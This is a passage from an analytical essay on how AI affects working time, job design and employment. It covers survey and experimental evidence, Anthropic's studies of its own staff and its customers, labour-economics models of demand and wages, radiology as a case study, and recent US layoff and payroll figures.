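The example is invented, and it's hard to say how often this happens. The Copilot experiment is a little reassuring. Workers with access didn't reply to more email conversations or complete more documents as main author, so they weren't flooding their colleagues with extra text. But the logs don't measure the quality of the text, and participants had an early tool that produced less of it than today's agents can.

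Rework is hard to measure for a similar reason. When someone finds a wrong figure in a report three weeks after it was written, the correction appears in the records as ordinary work on the report, often done by someone other than the original writer. Surveys that ask about the past week will miss it.

### More work and longer days

Extra work can also take up the saved time. EconoTimes' *Computer-Based U.S. Workers Report Higher Work Demands After AI Use* (2026) describes a poll of 1,068 full-time workers in computer-based jobs. Hubstaff, which sells time-tracking software, paid for the poll. Of the workers who used AI, 46% said they were expected to handle more work since they started using it, and 26% said they put saved time into additional tasks.

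The 26% is compatible with the 85% of Danish users who moved saved time to other tasks, because the two figures come from different questions. An analyst who saves an hour on email and uses it to finish a report that was already due has moved time to another task without taking on an additional one. Such a shift can improve the work or make the week less hectic, even if nobody's hours change.

*Has AI at Work Freed Up Your Time*, by Hamilton, summarises a study in which Ranganathan and Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, followed 200 workers at an American technology company for eight months. Work became more demanding as people took on a wider range of tasks, did more at once and moved into work outside their original roles. Ranganathan and Ye warned that the pace was unsustainable and that mental fatigue and poorer judgement were beginning to appear.

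The mechanism is plausible because AI makes it easy to start work that a person would previously have left to a specialist, and someone then has to finish it. But a study of one company can't easily separate the effect of AI from other changes there during those months, and people at technology firms probably have more freedom than most to expand their own jobs.

Some reports connect AI use with longer working days. Moore (2026), in *'The goal can't simply be AI usage'*, reports that people who use AI work up to 90 extra minutes a day. Wilkins (2026), in *Employees Who Use AI End Up Working Vastly More Time Per Day*, gives the same figure for heavy users. Ninety minutes is the top of the range, so the typical difference is smaller.

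A comparison between users and non-users can't show that AI lengthened anyone's day, because the heaviest users may already have been the busiest people. Suppose a firm has 100 busy employees who work 9.5 hours a day and 100 others who work 8. Busy people have more reason to look for help, so 60 of the busy employees use AI heavily, compared with 20 of the others. Even if AI changes nobody's hours, the 80 heavy users average 9.1 hours a day and the remaining 120 employees average 8.5, a difference of about 38 minutes.

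Ambition, seniority and the type of job could produce the same pattern. A software developer near a deadline may use AI all day and also stay late because of the deadline. Following the same people before and after they adopt AI would only partly solve this problem, since people may turn to AI just when their workload increases.

Random assignment removes this problem, and the results of the Copilot experiment, which used it, pointed to less work outside regular hours. The reports of longer days could still be right, because the experiment lasted only six months and employers had hardly begun to expect more from people with AI. It would have missed an increase in workload that builds up over a year or two as managers get used to faster output.

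Altemus's *Productivity Lab Findings* presents an analysis of 120,620 workers in the first half of 2026 by ActivTrak, which sells software that records how employees use their computers. Only 2% of the workers had reached the stage at which AI transforms workflows. The exact share doesn't mean much because ActivTrak defined the stages itself, but we would expect a low figure if most people fit AI into their existing workflows, as the Copilot users did.

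Such records don't depend on anyone's memory and can cover far more people than an experiment. They are good evidence of what people with different levels of AI use do all day, but comparing those people has the same flaw as the 90-minute figure. Software can also record that a document was open, but not whether the person was thinking about it.

### Why bosses report larger savings

In a study by monday.com, which sells work-management software, 43% of UK directors said AI had shortened the working day (Ingham, 2026, *AI has cut daily working time*). Most ordinary workers don't agree, according to *Bosses say using AI has shrunk their working day* (Cawley, 2026).

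More neutral surveys also find a gap, though a smaller one. Bick and colleagues put the time saving in the first quarter of 2026 at 3.5% of working hours in management occupations, 3.2% in business and financial operations, and 2.2% for all workers. In a 40-hour week, managers would save 84 minutes, compared with 52 for all workers. Lazer and colleagues also found that savings rose steeply with seniority, income and education.

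Higher adoption could explain much of the managers' larger saving. The averages include non-users, so a group with a higher share of users will show a larger saving even if each user gains the same. If about 63% of managers used AI in a given week, compared with 39% of all workers, that alone would produce the managers' 3.5%. The 63% figure is a calculation rather than a survey result, but it is plausible given that 80% of chief executives use AI at work.

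Managers also spend much of their time on tasks AI does well, such as reading long documents and preparing reports, and they can often hand the checking to someone else. If a director asks AI for a market summary and has an analyst verify it, the director saves an hour, but the analyst spends part of an hour checking the summary.

Control over working time probably explains why the gap is so wide in the monday.com study, which asked about the length of the day. A director who finishes early can go home, while an employee usually gets something else to do, so AI may save the employee just as much time without shortening her day. Bick and colleagues would count both savings, since their question compares the time needed for the same amount of work.

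Directors may also overestimate how much AI helps their staff, because rewarding enthusiasm for AI encourages employees to express it whether or not AI saves them time. In the monday.com study, 87% of directors said they now consider how well employees prompt AI when appraising them. Hale (2026), in *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses*, reports that employees exaggerate how much AI has helped them and feel pressure to use it even when it slows them down.

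## How firms reorganise jobs around AI

The firms in the Copilot experiment gave workers an AI tool without changing their jobs, and the workers kept doing the same mix of tasks. A firm can also use AI to change who does what. Suppose four management analysts each do whole studies, from gathering the data to advising the director. Adding AI to their existing jobs would help all four gather data and write drafts faster. The firm could instead have one analyst run the agents that gather data and write drafts for every study, while the other three interview staff and advise directors.

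Reorganising can save more time, because one person instead of four sets up and checks the agents' work. But the three analysts who advise directors no longer know the data first-hand. Their colleague has to tell them, for example, that last year's figures were based on a different definition of overtime.

### When a task can leave a job

*Messy Jobs* (2026), a book by the economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu, examines the cost of splitting up a job. In *May Your Job Be Messy*, Coy traces the book's central idea to Ronald Coase, who argued in 1937 that firms exist because coordinating through market contracts is costly. Garicano, Li and Wu similarly argue that one person diagnoses a patient, files the paperwork and reassures the family because three specialists would have to keep each other informed.

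AI can therefore take a task out of a job only if it can do the task and the firm can separate the task from the rest of the job at an acceptable cost. Briefly's *AI threatens jobs that can be 'unbundled'* quotes three things that make separation costly:

- One person has to accept liability for all the tasks.
- Doing one task improves performance at another.
- All the tasks need the same context.

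Delegating one task to an AI agent can make another task take longer, which is easy to overlook. Suppose an analyst spends six hours writing up interview notes, and an agent could do it with two hours of instruction and checking. Delegation saves four hours on the write-up, but the analyst used to work out the recommendation while writing. If the recommendation now takes three hours longer, the net saving is one hour. If it takes five hours longer, the firm loses an hour, even if the write-up is perfect. The break-even formula for delegation leaves out this loss because it falls on a different task.

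In the economists' formal model, a job consists of two tasks. AI can either assist with one of them or do it alone while a person does the other. If the tasks are easy to separate (a "weak bundle"), AI takes one over and the person's job becomes narrower. If they are hard to separate (a "strong bundle"), AI makes the person better at the job without replacing them, which also protects workers' share of the revenue. Capitalisn't's *The One Thing That Could Decide If AI Takes Your Job*, a podcast episode with Garicano, sums up the prediction that the messiest jobs will survive, rather than the hardest. AI can take over a difficult tax calculation from an accountant if the client's file contains everything needed for it, while the accountant may still make an easy phone call to a nervous client.

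A job that is hard to split today may be much easier to split in five years, however. Firms can write down context that only one employee used to know, and an AI agent with access to every message in the company may already have much of it. In the model of *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, automation splits a job when the machine has standardised interfaces, but can widen the job when operating the machine requires the worker's own context. In the chain model of Demirer and colleagues, AI can also either narrow or widen jobs.

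The theory is also hard to test. O\*NET lists tasks but not the cost of separating them, and if economists call a bundle strong because the job survived, the argument becomes circular. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) says there is limited direct evidence on how AI reshapes the bundles of tasks within real projects. Some of the most detailed evidence on individual firms comes from an AI developer.

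### Anthropic's study of its own workforce

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) is a study of the authors' own employer, which has built its workflows around Claude. It draws on employment records, logs of AI use, output figures, a staff survey, messaging patterns, calendars, interviewers' scorecards and interviews with 17 employees. The company's previous study of itself (Anthropic, 2025) relied more on people's impressions, which it gathered through a survey of 132 engineers and researchers and 53 interviews, though it also used usage data.

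The size of the results depends on how the researchers defined each measure. Park's *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, gives most of the definitions.

| Measure | Result | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Agent hours per employee hour | 6 in August 2026, and 19 in research | Running time of sessions that employees direct, without waits over 30 minutes, against 40 hours a week per employee |
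| Code per engineer | About 5 times the level of December 2025 | Number of commits (saved changes to code) |
| Time agents spend waiting for a person | About 80% of session time | Session logs |
| Managing agents | 22% of sessions, up from 10% | An AI classifier's reading of 2,000 one-line chat summaries |
| Time to read a week of agents' output | From 12 hours in marketing to 424 in engineering and research | Length of the output, at 250 words a minute |
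| Time in meetings | 20% more than a year earlier for the median employee | Calendars |

A ratio of six to one means that agents ran for 240 hours for every 40-hour week an employee worked. An agent can start subagents that work on parts of its task at the same time, and the measure adds up all their hours, so ten subagents that run for six minutes each count as one hour. The ratio shows how heavily Anthropic uses agents but doesn't measure the value of their work.

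The output figures are closer to what a business cares about, but harder to credit to AI. Anthropic tripled in size within a year and its revenue rose sharply, so sales staff may have closed more deals because more customers wanted Claude. The researchers tried to isolate AI's effect on engineers by following 192 who adopted coding agents and comparing them with 74 who had not yet done so, according to Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*. They adjusted for each person's usual output and for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Commits rose significantly after adoption, but Wilmers and colleagues caution that adoption wasn't random and that more code isn't necessarily better code.

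They also checked quality by comparing code that agents wrote with code the same person wrote by hand in the same month and the same part of the codebase. People deleted or reversed both kinds about equally often within 90 days. This makes it unlikely that agents produce much worse code, but code can also remain because nobody has looked at it again, which is more likely when there is five times as much of it.

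### Attention as the limit

If an agent spends 80% of a one-hour session waiting for a person to respond, it works for 12 minutes and waits for 48. Doubling the agent's speed would shorten the session by 6 minutes, while halving the person's response time would shorten it by 24. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention has become the bottleneck for agents' output.

In *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, a software engineer's commentary, Hochstein (2026) notes that an engineer would need 424 hours to read what their agents produce in a 168-hour week. Someone who set aside ten hours would get through 2.4% of it. Much of this output is probably intermediate work that nobody needs to read, but the engineer still has to find the parts that matter. Agents aren't much help with that. According to one engineer, they ask for help with trivial problems as urgently as with serious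 ones.

Employees respond with what the study calls "meta-work". They write standing instructions for agents, build dashboards to monitor them, and set one agent to review another. Meta-work made up 22% of employees' sessions with Claude, while the other 78% still dealt with the work itself. Some accounts, including Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), wrongly present the 22% as a share of employees' time.

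Employees also spend more time in meetings. Part of the increase comes from the company's expansion and its hiring for non-technical roles (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention*, 2026), but technical staff who manage nobody also spent 16% more time in meetings. The company explains this by saying that trust and accountability between people matter, and several employees called face-to-face collaboration indispensable (ifeng, *Anthropic报告*, 2026). People who can each start a large project in an afternoon may also need to agree more often on which projects to start.

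Some jobs at Anthropic changed almost completely. One product design team used to write short texts for the company's website, including the greetings that Claude users see. In spring 2026 the team began using AI to write them, and then moved on to writing prompts and tests for Claude. Quiroz-Gutierrez also reports that employees with at least a year at the company were 50% more likely to change departments in a given month in 2026 than in 2025.

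Hiring managers now put more weight on autonomy and judgement, and less on expertise in one field. One of them told the researchers that models will probably stay better at some fields than others, so the team needs people who can move to the fields where models are weak. Juniors also now make up a smaller share of Anthropic's technical hires.

### What one AI developer can show about other firms

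Bot Mutiny relays criticism of Anthropic that outside researchers gave the Guardian when the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Julián Posada, a social scientist at Yale, said that the company's report reads like the work of a company that wants investors, and that no outside auditor had assessed it. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute called it "shortsighted" to shift software development to AI while hiring fewer beginners.

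Posada's objection doesn't show that any figure is wrong. But Anthropic chose which measures to report, and it published only aggregate results, so nobody outside the company can reproduce them.

Hochstein objects that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business, a problem that would remain even if every figure were right. An agent that waits while its user has lunch costs the company very little. The wait matters only if the agent's next task is worth more than what the person is doing instead. The 80% figure therefore shows where a session gets held up but doesn't measure how much the company would gain by speeding it up.

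Anthropic is still useful evidence because it lacks the usual obstacles to adoption. Its employees have the company's own models, know how to use them, and feel what one described as "eternal pressure" to use Claude for everything. If even they run short of attention, other firms can't expect better tools alone to solve the problem.

The size of the effects at Anthropic is a poor guide to what other firms will see. Much of Anthropic's work is code, which people can test without reading every line. A company that triples in size can easily find new jobs for its copywriters, especially when it needs people to write prompts for its own product. Anthropic's employees also own shares, so they gain if AI makes the company more valuable. An insurer with a steady headcount and claims handlers who are paid only a salary has few of these advantages.

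### Interviews at 58 client companies

In November 2026, three of the same researchers, Wilmers, Massenkoff and McCrory, looked beyond Anthropic. Their *Working with AI*, which is separate from the Microsoft study of Copilot conversations with the same title, draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026), a Chinese account of the findings, adds that the companies were American and ranged from century-old manufacturers and law firms to startups built around AI.

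The researchers describe three patterns of adoption: top-down automation, bottom-up experimentation, and reorganisation around AI. The most valuable uses often came from the third, in which companies changed roles and workplaces to suit the technology. One description of this approach, which Cawley (2026) uses for a headline, is to "shift people's jobs toward the tasks that AI can't yet accomplish".

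At one law firm, AI can now draft some legal documents, a task that also taught junior lawyers their trade. The firm now has junior and senior lawyers review the AI's first draft together, so that the juniors still develop judgement. Juniors check these documents instead of drafting them, and seniors have taken on some teaching. This takes some of the time that AI saves, but the firm would otherwise need another way to train its future senior lawyers. *Messy Jobs* would also predict this arrangement when doing one task improves performance at another.

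In other cases, employees took on work outside their occupation. A former airport operations manager built software to track vehicles. A quality inspector at a chemical plant, who had never programmed, built a program to monitor filtration rates. According to Huxiu, the inspector didn't know the language was called Python until learning it from Claude.

Somebody has to maintain a tool after it is built, so building one doesn't make software development part of the builder's job. The operations director of a large law firm planned to build a recruitment dashboard with AI but gave up the idea after working out what it would cost. In the terms of *Messy Jobs*, it is easy to separate writing the first version from a programmer's job, but hard to separate the years of maintenance.

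Letting everyone experiment can also move work onto colleagues. Interviewees described "Claude grenades", such as seven pages of AI-written instructions that a heavy user sends to the IT team. The sender may spend seconds on a message that takes the recipient more than ten minutes to understand. This supports the earlier worry about time savings that only the sender notices, although a few interviews aren't enough to show how common the problem is.

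### Who gained, and who was not hired

Huxiu reports that only two of these companies abolished posts and dismissed the people in them because of AI, while about two-thirds hired fewer people than they otherwise would have. One startup said it would need four times as many employees without AI. Nine companies cut back on outsourced work such as software development, customer service and legal services. Any job losses from those cutbacks would be at suppliers, which the researchers didn't interview.

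Among uses of AI with an identifiable benefit, 55% raised the company's output and 19% cut its costs. Only 7% directly benefited employees, and 1% gave them more rest. Employees may respond by hiding the time they save. One executive found that staff wouldn't say how much time AI saved them, because they wanted to keep the ten hours a week for walking their dogs. This secrecy makes jobs harder to redesign, because managers can't reassign hours they don't know about. Some supervisors used AI-generated reports on workloads and error rates to ask employees why they had slowed down, which probably gives employees another reason to hide the time they save.

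These interviews are better evidence of how companies reorganise than of how often they do it. Every company in the sample was an Anthropic customer, so the sample excluded firms that had tried Claude and dropped it, and managers may exaggerate their success when they talk to a supplier. The two-thirds figure also depends on managers' guesses about how many people they would have hired without AI, and a manager who cut hiring for other reasons may prefer to credit new technology. The complaints about grenades, surveillance and hidden time are easier to believe because they don't help Anthropic sell Claude.

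### More complex work, or more supervision

At Anthropic and its customers, people mostly keep the work of deciding what AI should do, checking the results, taking responsibility for them, and dealing with colleagues and clients. CAMO, at the University of Hong Kong, gives a very similar list in its summary of *Messy Jobs*, which describes jobs as bundles of judgement, coordination, accountability, tacit knowledge and relationships.

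For some people, reorganising jobs around AI means doing more of the work they are best at. An Anthropic account executive estimated that Claude had automated about 20% of routine work, such as drafting emails and updating customer records, and another employee said the time saved allowed 30% more customer meetings, according to Wallstreetcn. An administrative assistant who built an agent to manage calendars and sort email said the team was moving towards coordination and planning.

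The work people keep isn't always complex. Supervision can mean deciding whether to accept an unusual contract clause, which requires context and judgement, or repeatedly giving an agent permission to open a folder, which requires neither. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) reports that when Anthropic surveyed its staff in April 2026, 20% of the answers to an open question about their daily work described a shift from doing the work to managing Claudes. None of the study's main measures shows whether the remaining work is harder than before. The preference for judgement in new hires suggests that it is, but a company would also want good judgement in people who mostly approve agents' requests. The evidence for more supervision is therefore stronger than the evidence for more complex work.

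Supervision also makes it harder to take responsibility for the results. In Anthropic's finance and accounting teams, reading everything the agents produce in a week would take an employee 43 hours, so people there must be answering for work they have only partly read. At the law firm, two lawyers go through the AI's draft together, so the people responsible for it know what it says, but the firm can produce only as much as its lawyers have time to read.

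## What decides whether time savings cut jobs

If AI lets each of a firm's 100 analysts produce 20% more reports, 83 analysts can produce about as many as all 100 did before. But if clients order 20% more reports, the firm still needs all 100, and if they order 40% more, it has to hire. The same time saving can cut jobs or create them, depending on how much more clients buy and whether the extra work still requires people.

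### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, distinguish three effects of technology on the demand for labour:

- Displacement: machines take over tasks that people used to do.
- Productivity: cheaper production raises output, so firms need more people for the tasks machines don't do.
- Reinstatement: technology creates new tasks that people do better than machines. Computers, for example, created work in database design and computer security.

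They measure labour demand by the wage bill, the total that employers pay for labour:

wage bill = value added × labour share

Value added is what remains of a firm's sales after it has paid for materials and other inputs, and the labour share is the part of value added that goes to workers. Suppose a firm has value added of $10 million and a labour share of 60%, so its wage bill is $6 million. It then automates some tasks, and the labour share falls to 50%. The wage bill falls to $5.5 million if value added rises by 10%, but grows to $6.5 million if value added rises by 30%.

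A mediocre technology can be worse for workers than a much better one. If a clerk costs $100 for a batch of claims, software that processes the batch for $95 displaces as much labour as software that does it for $10. But the $95 software saves the firm only $5, which leaves little room to cut prices and expand. Acemoglu and Restrepo call these "so-so technologies" and give the example of automated customer service, which replaced many human agents although most people consider it poor.

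They also estimated how much each effect changed the US wage bill per head of population:

| Average change per year | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | −0.48% | −0.70% |
| Reinstatement | +0.47% | +0.35% |
| Productivity | +2.4% | +1.54% |
| Wage bill per head, including smaller effects | +2.5% | +1.33% |

In the first period, new tasks made up for almost all the displacement. In the second, they made up for only half of it, and productivity also grew more slowly.

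Acemoglu and Restrepo used changes in each industry's labour share to infer how tasks moved between people and machines. They adjusted for changes in wages and the cost of capital, then counted the remaining falls in labour share as displacement and the remaining rises as reinstatement. Anything else that shifts income from workers to owners, such as weaker competition between firms, would also look like displacement. Their data end before generative AI, which has created some new tasks, such as checking AI output.

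### How much more customers buy

The size of the productivity effect depends on demand elasticity, the percentage by which demand for a product rises when its price falls by 1%. Bessen (2019) uses this elasticity in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* to work out how employment changes when workers become more productive.

Let A be output per worker and w the wage. If labour is the only cost and competition pushes the price down to that cost, the price is p = w/A. With a constant elasticity e, customers buy D = k × p^(−e), where k stands for the size of the market. The number of workers, L, is total output divided by output per worker:

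L = D / A = k × w^(−e) × A^(e − 1)

If the wage and the size of the market stay the same, employment changes in proportion to A^(e − 1). It rises if e is above 1 and falls if e is below 1.

Suppose output per worker rises by 20%, so the price falls by about 17%. If the price elasticity of demand, e, is 0.5, customers buy 9.5% more and employment falls by about 9% (1.2^−0.5 ≈ 0.913). If e is 1.5, they buy 31% more and employment rises by about 10% (1.2^0.5 ≈ 1.095).

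Firms with little competition may keep the gain as profit. If they don't cut prices at all, sales stay the same and employment falls by 17%, whatever the elasticity of demand.

| Elasticity | All of the saving goes into lower prices | Half does | None does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −9% | −13% | −17% |
| 1 | 0% | −9% | −17% |
| 1.5 | +10% | −5% | −17% |

When firms pass on only half the saving, the elasticity has to be above about 2.1 for employment to grow. The same is true if labour is only half of the product's cost, because the price then falls by half as much. Owners may spend or invest their extra profit, which creates work, but probably in other occupations. If workers get the whole gain as higher pay, the price stays the same, so the firm still needs fewer of them.

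A 20% gain is also far larger than the average so far. If American workers turned all of the 2.2% of working hours they save into extra output, employment would fall by only about 1% with an elasticity of 0.5 and rise by only about 1% with an elasticity of 1.5.

An industry's elasticity can change over time. Bessen reports that output per worker in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold in the nineteenth century while consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, which implies more than three times as many workers. But production jobs in the main branch of the US textile industry fell from over 300,000 in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011, partly because of foreign trade. When cloth was expensive, people bought only the clothes they needed most. Cheaper cloth let them buy more clothes and then curtains, but once they had enough of these, further price cuts increased sales only a little.

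For office work, the equivalent question is how many potential customers want the product but can't afford it. A small company that has never paid for a management study might buy one at a tenth of the price, but it won't file a second tax return just because accountants are cheaper. Fortune (2026) doubts that cheaper legal memos and consulting presentations will find many new buyers, because firms may already have been buying most of what they needed. New demand is hard to predict because it would come from people who aren't customers yet.

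### Which tasks disappear, and what happens to pay

Pay and employment don't have to move in the same direction. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, compare two clerical occupations that both involved a lot of routine work before computers took over much of it. The figures, adjusted for inflation, come from their longer paper, *Expertise*:

| | Jobs in 1980 | Jobs in 2018 | Hourly pay in 1980 | Hourly pay in 2018 |
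|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping and accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Accounting software took over the easier part of accounting clerks' work, such as filing and basic arithmetic, and left them with difficult reconciliations and other problems. Fewer people could do the job that remained, so pay rose by 39% while employment fell by 32%. For inventory clerks, scanners and stock systems took over the harder part, such as tracking goods and calculating prices. Almost anyone can do the remaining counting and shelving, so employment rose by 175% while pay fell by 13%.

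Autor and Thompson's model assumes that everyone in an occupation must do all of its tasks that haven't been automated, and that a more expert worker can do a less expert worker's tasks but not the reverse. Under these assumptions, automation can change how many people qualify for a job as well as how many of them employers want.

They tested this on 303 US occupations by comparing task descriptions from 1977 and 2018. They measured the expertise a task requires by the vocabulary in its description, assuming that expert tasks are described with rare words specific to one field. When the expertise an occupation required rose by one standard deviation, its pay rose by about 18%. Employment tended to fall in occupations that came to require more expertise and to rise in those that came to require less.

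Autor and Thompson acknowledge in a footnote that accounting clerk jobs may have declined because companies already had all the bookkeeping they wanted. Their model rules this out by assuming an elasticity above 1. The rise in pay supports their main explanation, since weaker demand alone would normally push pay down. But average pay also rises when the lowest-paid people leave. If half of 100 clerks earn $10 an hour and half earn $20, and 30 of the lower-paid clerks leave, the average rises from $15 to $17.14 without a raise for anyone.

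The average for an occupation can also conceal gains for some workers and losses for others. Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, estimated workers' skills at different tasks from US career histories, then simulated the effects of language models automating the most exposed tasks. In the simulation, office and administrative workers who were best at processing information moved to other occupations and lost pay, while those who were better at dealing with customers or coordinating work stayed and gained. These results are projections from a model that holds the price of each occupation's output fixed, so they leave out the demand effects described above.

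### Radiology as a test

In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He expected AI to do better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten (Chicago Booth Review, *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, 2026). But the number of active radiologists in the US grew by about 10% over the next decade, and their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, 2026). Hinton has since said that he meant only image analysis.

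AI has made a lot of progress on that task. *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Wu, 2026) describes systems that find abnormalities, measure tumours, move urgent scans to the front of the queue and sometimes write a preliminary interpretation. By December 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised 1,039 AI tools for medical imaging, according to Applied Radiation Oncology's *Radiology AI Tools Dominate Latest FDA Device Approvals* (2026). The number of authorisations doesn't show how useful the tools are, and AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reports that only 0.3% of the radiology tools have a registered trial.

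Some of the best evidence comes from a randomised trial of breast cancer screening with over 100,000 Swedish women. ecancer reports that AI reduced radiologists' screen-reading work by 44%, compared with the standard practice of having two people read each scan. Between screenings, doctors found 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it (HealthDay, 2026). The trial established that screening with AI was no worse on this measure, but not that it was better.

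But reading scans is only part of the job. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* cites a 2012 study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images. If AI cut the time for all of that work by 44%, they would save 16% of their total time and could handle about 19% more patients, close to the 20% gain in the example above. Radiologists who work remotely probably spend more of their time reading scans and would save more.

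Hospitals also have strong reasons to keep a person in charge. Medicare and Medicaid, the US public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Mousa adds that malpractice insurance often excludes diagnoses that software makes alone.

Meanwhile, demand for scans has grown. Older people need more of them, and Issue Number One (2026) reports that doctors also order more because they fear lawsuits. Faster service probably helps too, because a long wait discourages use much as a high price does. According to Mousa, when hospitals replaced film with digital images, the typical wait for an X-ray report for patients discharged from emergency departments fell from 76 hours to 38, and scans per insured American rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008.

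Whether such growth creates jobs depends on how much faster radiologists become. At one Vancouver hospital, the switch to digital images raised their productivity by 27% for ordinary X-rays and 98% for CT scans. Handling 60% more scans would take 26% more radiologists with the X-ray gain but 19% fewer with the CT gain. Mousa says that no radiologists lost their jobs. The comparison is rough, though, because the 60% covers all types of scan in another country.

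Radiology is strong evidence that AI can do a central task well without reducing employment, but weaker evidence that AI creates jobs by making that task cheaper. An ageing population would have needed more scans anyway, and Mousa cites an estimate that only 48% of radiologists used AI in 2024. Issue Number One reports that the tools need so much oversight that they aren't yet easing workloads.

More scans also require more people to take them. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, puts the San Francisco Bay Area's shortage of radiologic technologists at roughly 600, against a current workforce of about 2,920. Jones works on a programme that trains technologists, but the estimate comes from a labour-market data company.

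### When extra demand doesn't need people

By contrast, Fortune points out that software eliminated many bookkeeping jobs even as the wider accounting industry grew. A company needs only one set of books, however cheap they become, and software can add up a ledger without a licensed person reading the result.

Even very elastic demand doesn't protect an occupation if AI can do the extra work alone. The elasticity formula assumes that AI makes workers faster but that each additional unit of output still takes some of their time. Content moderation, the work of deciding whether posts break a platform's rules, no longer fits that assumption. Mousa reports that machines make 94% of these decisions at Facebook and 98% at Instagram. People make the other 6% at Facebook, so at that share the total number of decisions would have to be almost 17 times as large for people to make as many as Facebook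 and its machines make together now.

Translation and some freelance writing could change in the same way. Suppose a company pays a freelancer to translate 100 pages of product manuals a year. AI makes translation so cheap that the company now translates 1,000 pages, but it has a person check only the 50 pages with safety warnings, and checking a page takes half as long as translating one did. Demand for translation grows tenfold, while the human work falls by 75%, from 100 pages' worth to 25.

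This example is invented, and the outcome depends on what the client is buying. A client can use a translated manual without knowing who translated it. A court may require a qualified translator to vouch for a document, much as Medicare requires a physician. A shop that orders 500 product descriptions needs only text, but a magazine may also be paying a freelance writer to find and interview people.

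### Why layoffs usually come last

A firm that needs fewer people can wait for employees to leave instead of dismissing them. In the example with an elasticity of 0.5, a firm with 100 analysts now needs 91. If ten leave in a normal year, the firm can reach 91 within a year by hiring one replacement instead of ten, which cuts employment by 9% but that year's hiring by 90%.

A firm that waits for staff to leave instead of laying them off pays no severance. It can start hiring again if the AI helps less than expected or if lower prices bring in more clients than expected. It has no control over who leaves, but it can decide which positions to refill. Layoffs would also give the remaining staff a good reason to hide how much time AI saves them, which some employees already do.

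Contractors are even easier to cut, because the firm can let a contract expire or stop placing orders. Outsourced work is also often easier for AI to take over. The firm has already separated it from its employees' jobs and written instructions for an outsider, which is much of what an AI agent needs.

The interviews at companies that use Claude fit this account, since slower hiring and cuts to outsourced work were both more common there than dismissals.

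Some firms cut jobs faster than people leave. If the firm with 100 analysts keeps the whole gain as profit, it needs only 83 of them, and waiting for enough people to leave would take nearly two years even if it hired no one. An owner who wants the profit sooner, or a company short of cash, may lay people off instead.

An opinion piece in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) lists Block, Meta, Oracle and Microsoft among the technology companies that have laid off workers or paid them to leave and given AI as the reason. It says these companies may be correcting earlier over-hiring and telling investors what they most want to hear. Announced layoffs can therefore overstate the effect of AI at some firms. They also miss the effect at firms that stop hiring, where applicants lose out.

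## Employment and wages so far

US unemployment was only 4.0% in November 2026, but employers had almost stopped adding jobs. Payrolls shrank by 6,000 that month, while analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000 (Rainey, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, 2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics also revised its September and October figures down by 78,000 jobs. The unemployment rate fell in November because many people stopped looking for work and so no longer counted as unemployed. The labour force shrank by about 178,000 that month and by a million over the year.

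Economists at Goldman Sachs describe the labor market as "low-hire, low-fire." In September, employers hired the equivalent of 3.4% of their payrolls and laid off 1%, according to Lichtenberg's *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (2026). In early November, the four-week average of new unemployment claims was 195,000, the lowest on record.

National job totals can't show whether AI has reduced employment, because a moderate effect would be too small to see in them. In June, Goldman estimated that AI was reducing employment by about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries it affects. That is 22,000 jobs over two months, less than a third of the correction to the national totals for September and October.

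### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Goldman also counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026 (Lichtenberg, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, 2026). This averages about 5,000 a month, equal to 0.3% of the 1.6 million layoffs in September 2026.

The count is unreliable. Like any tally of announced layoffs, it misses firms that stop hiring, and it may include companies that blame AI for layoffs that correct earlier over-hiring. A company may also cut jobs to pay for AI, not because AI can do the work. Andy Challenger, whose firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas keeps a similar count, said in April that the money for those roles was going to AI, whether or not AI was replacing the jobs.

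Challenger's monthly figures also change too fast to be a good measure of what AI can do. Employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 job cuts in May, about 40% of all the cuts they announced that month, but for only 1,265 in October. This 97% drop probably happened because different companies were announcing cuts, or because companies were explaining them differently.

Goldman's comparison of industries is more informative. Employment has been weak in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs, and payrolls outside manufacturing have grown more slowly where more businesses use AI. These industries differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of AI. The AI boom has also created work. Goldman estimates that construction jobs linked to data centres are 319,000 above their usual trend. However, these jobs end when the buildings are finished, and few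 graphic designers could take them.

### What payroll records show about young workers

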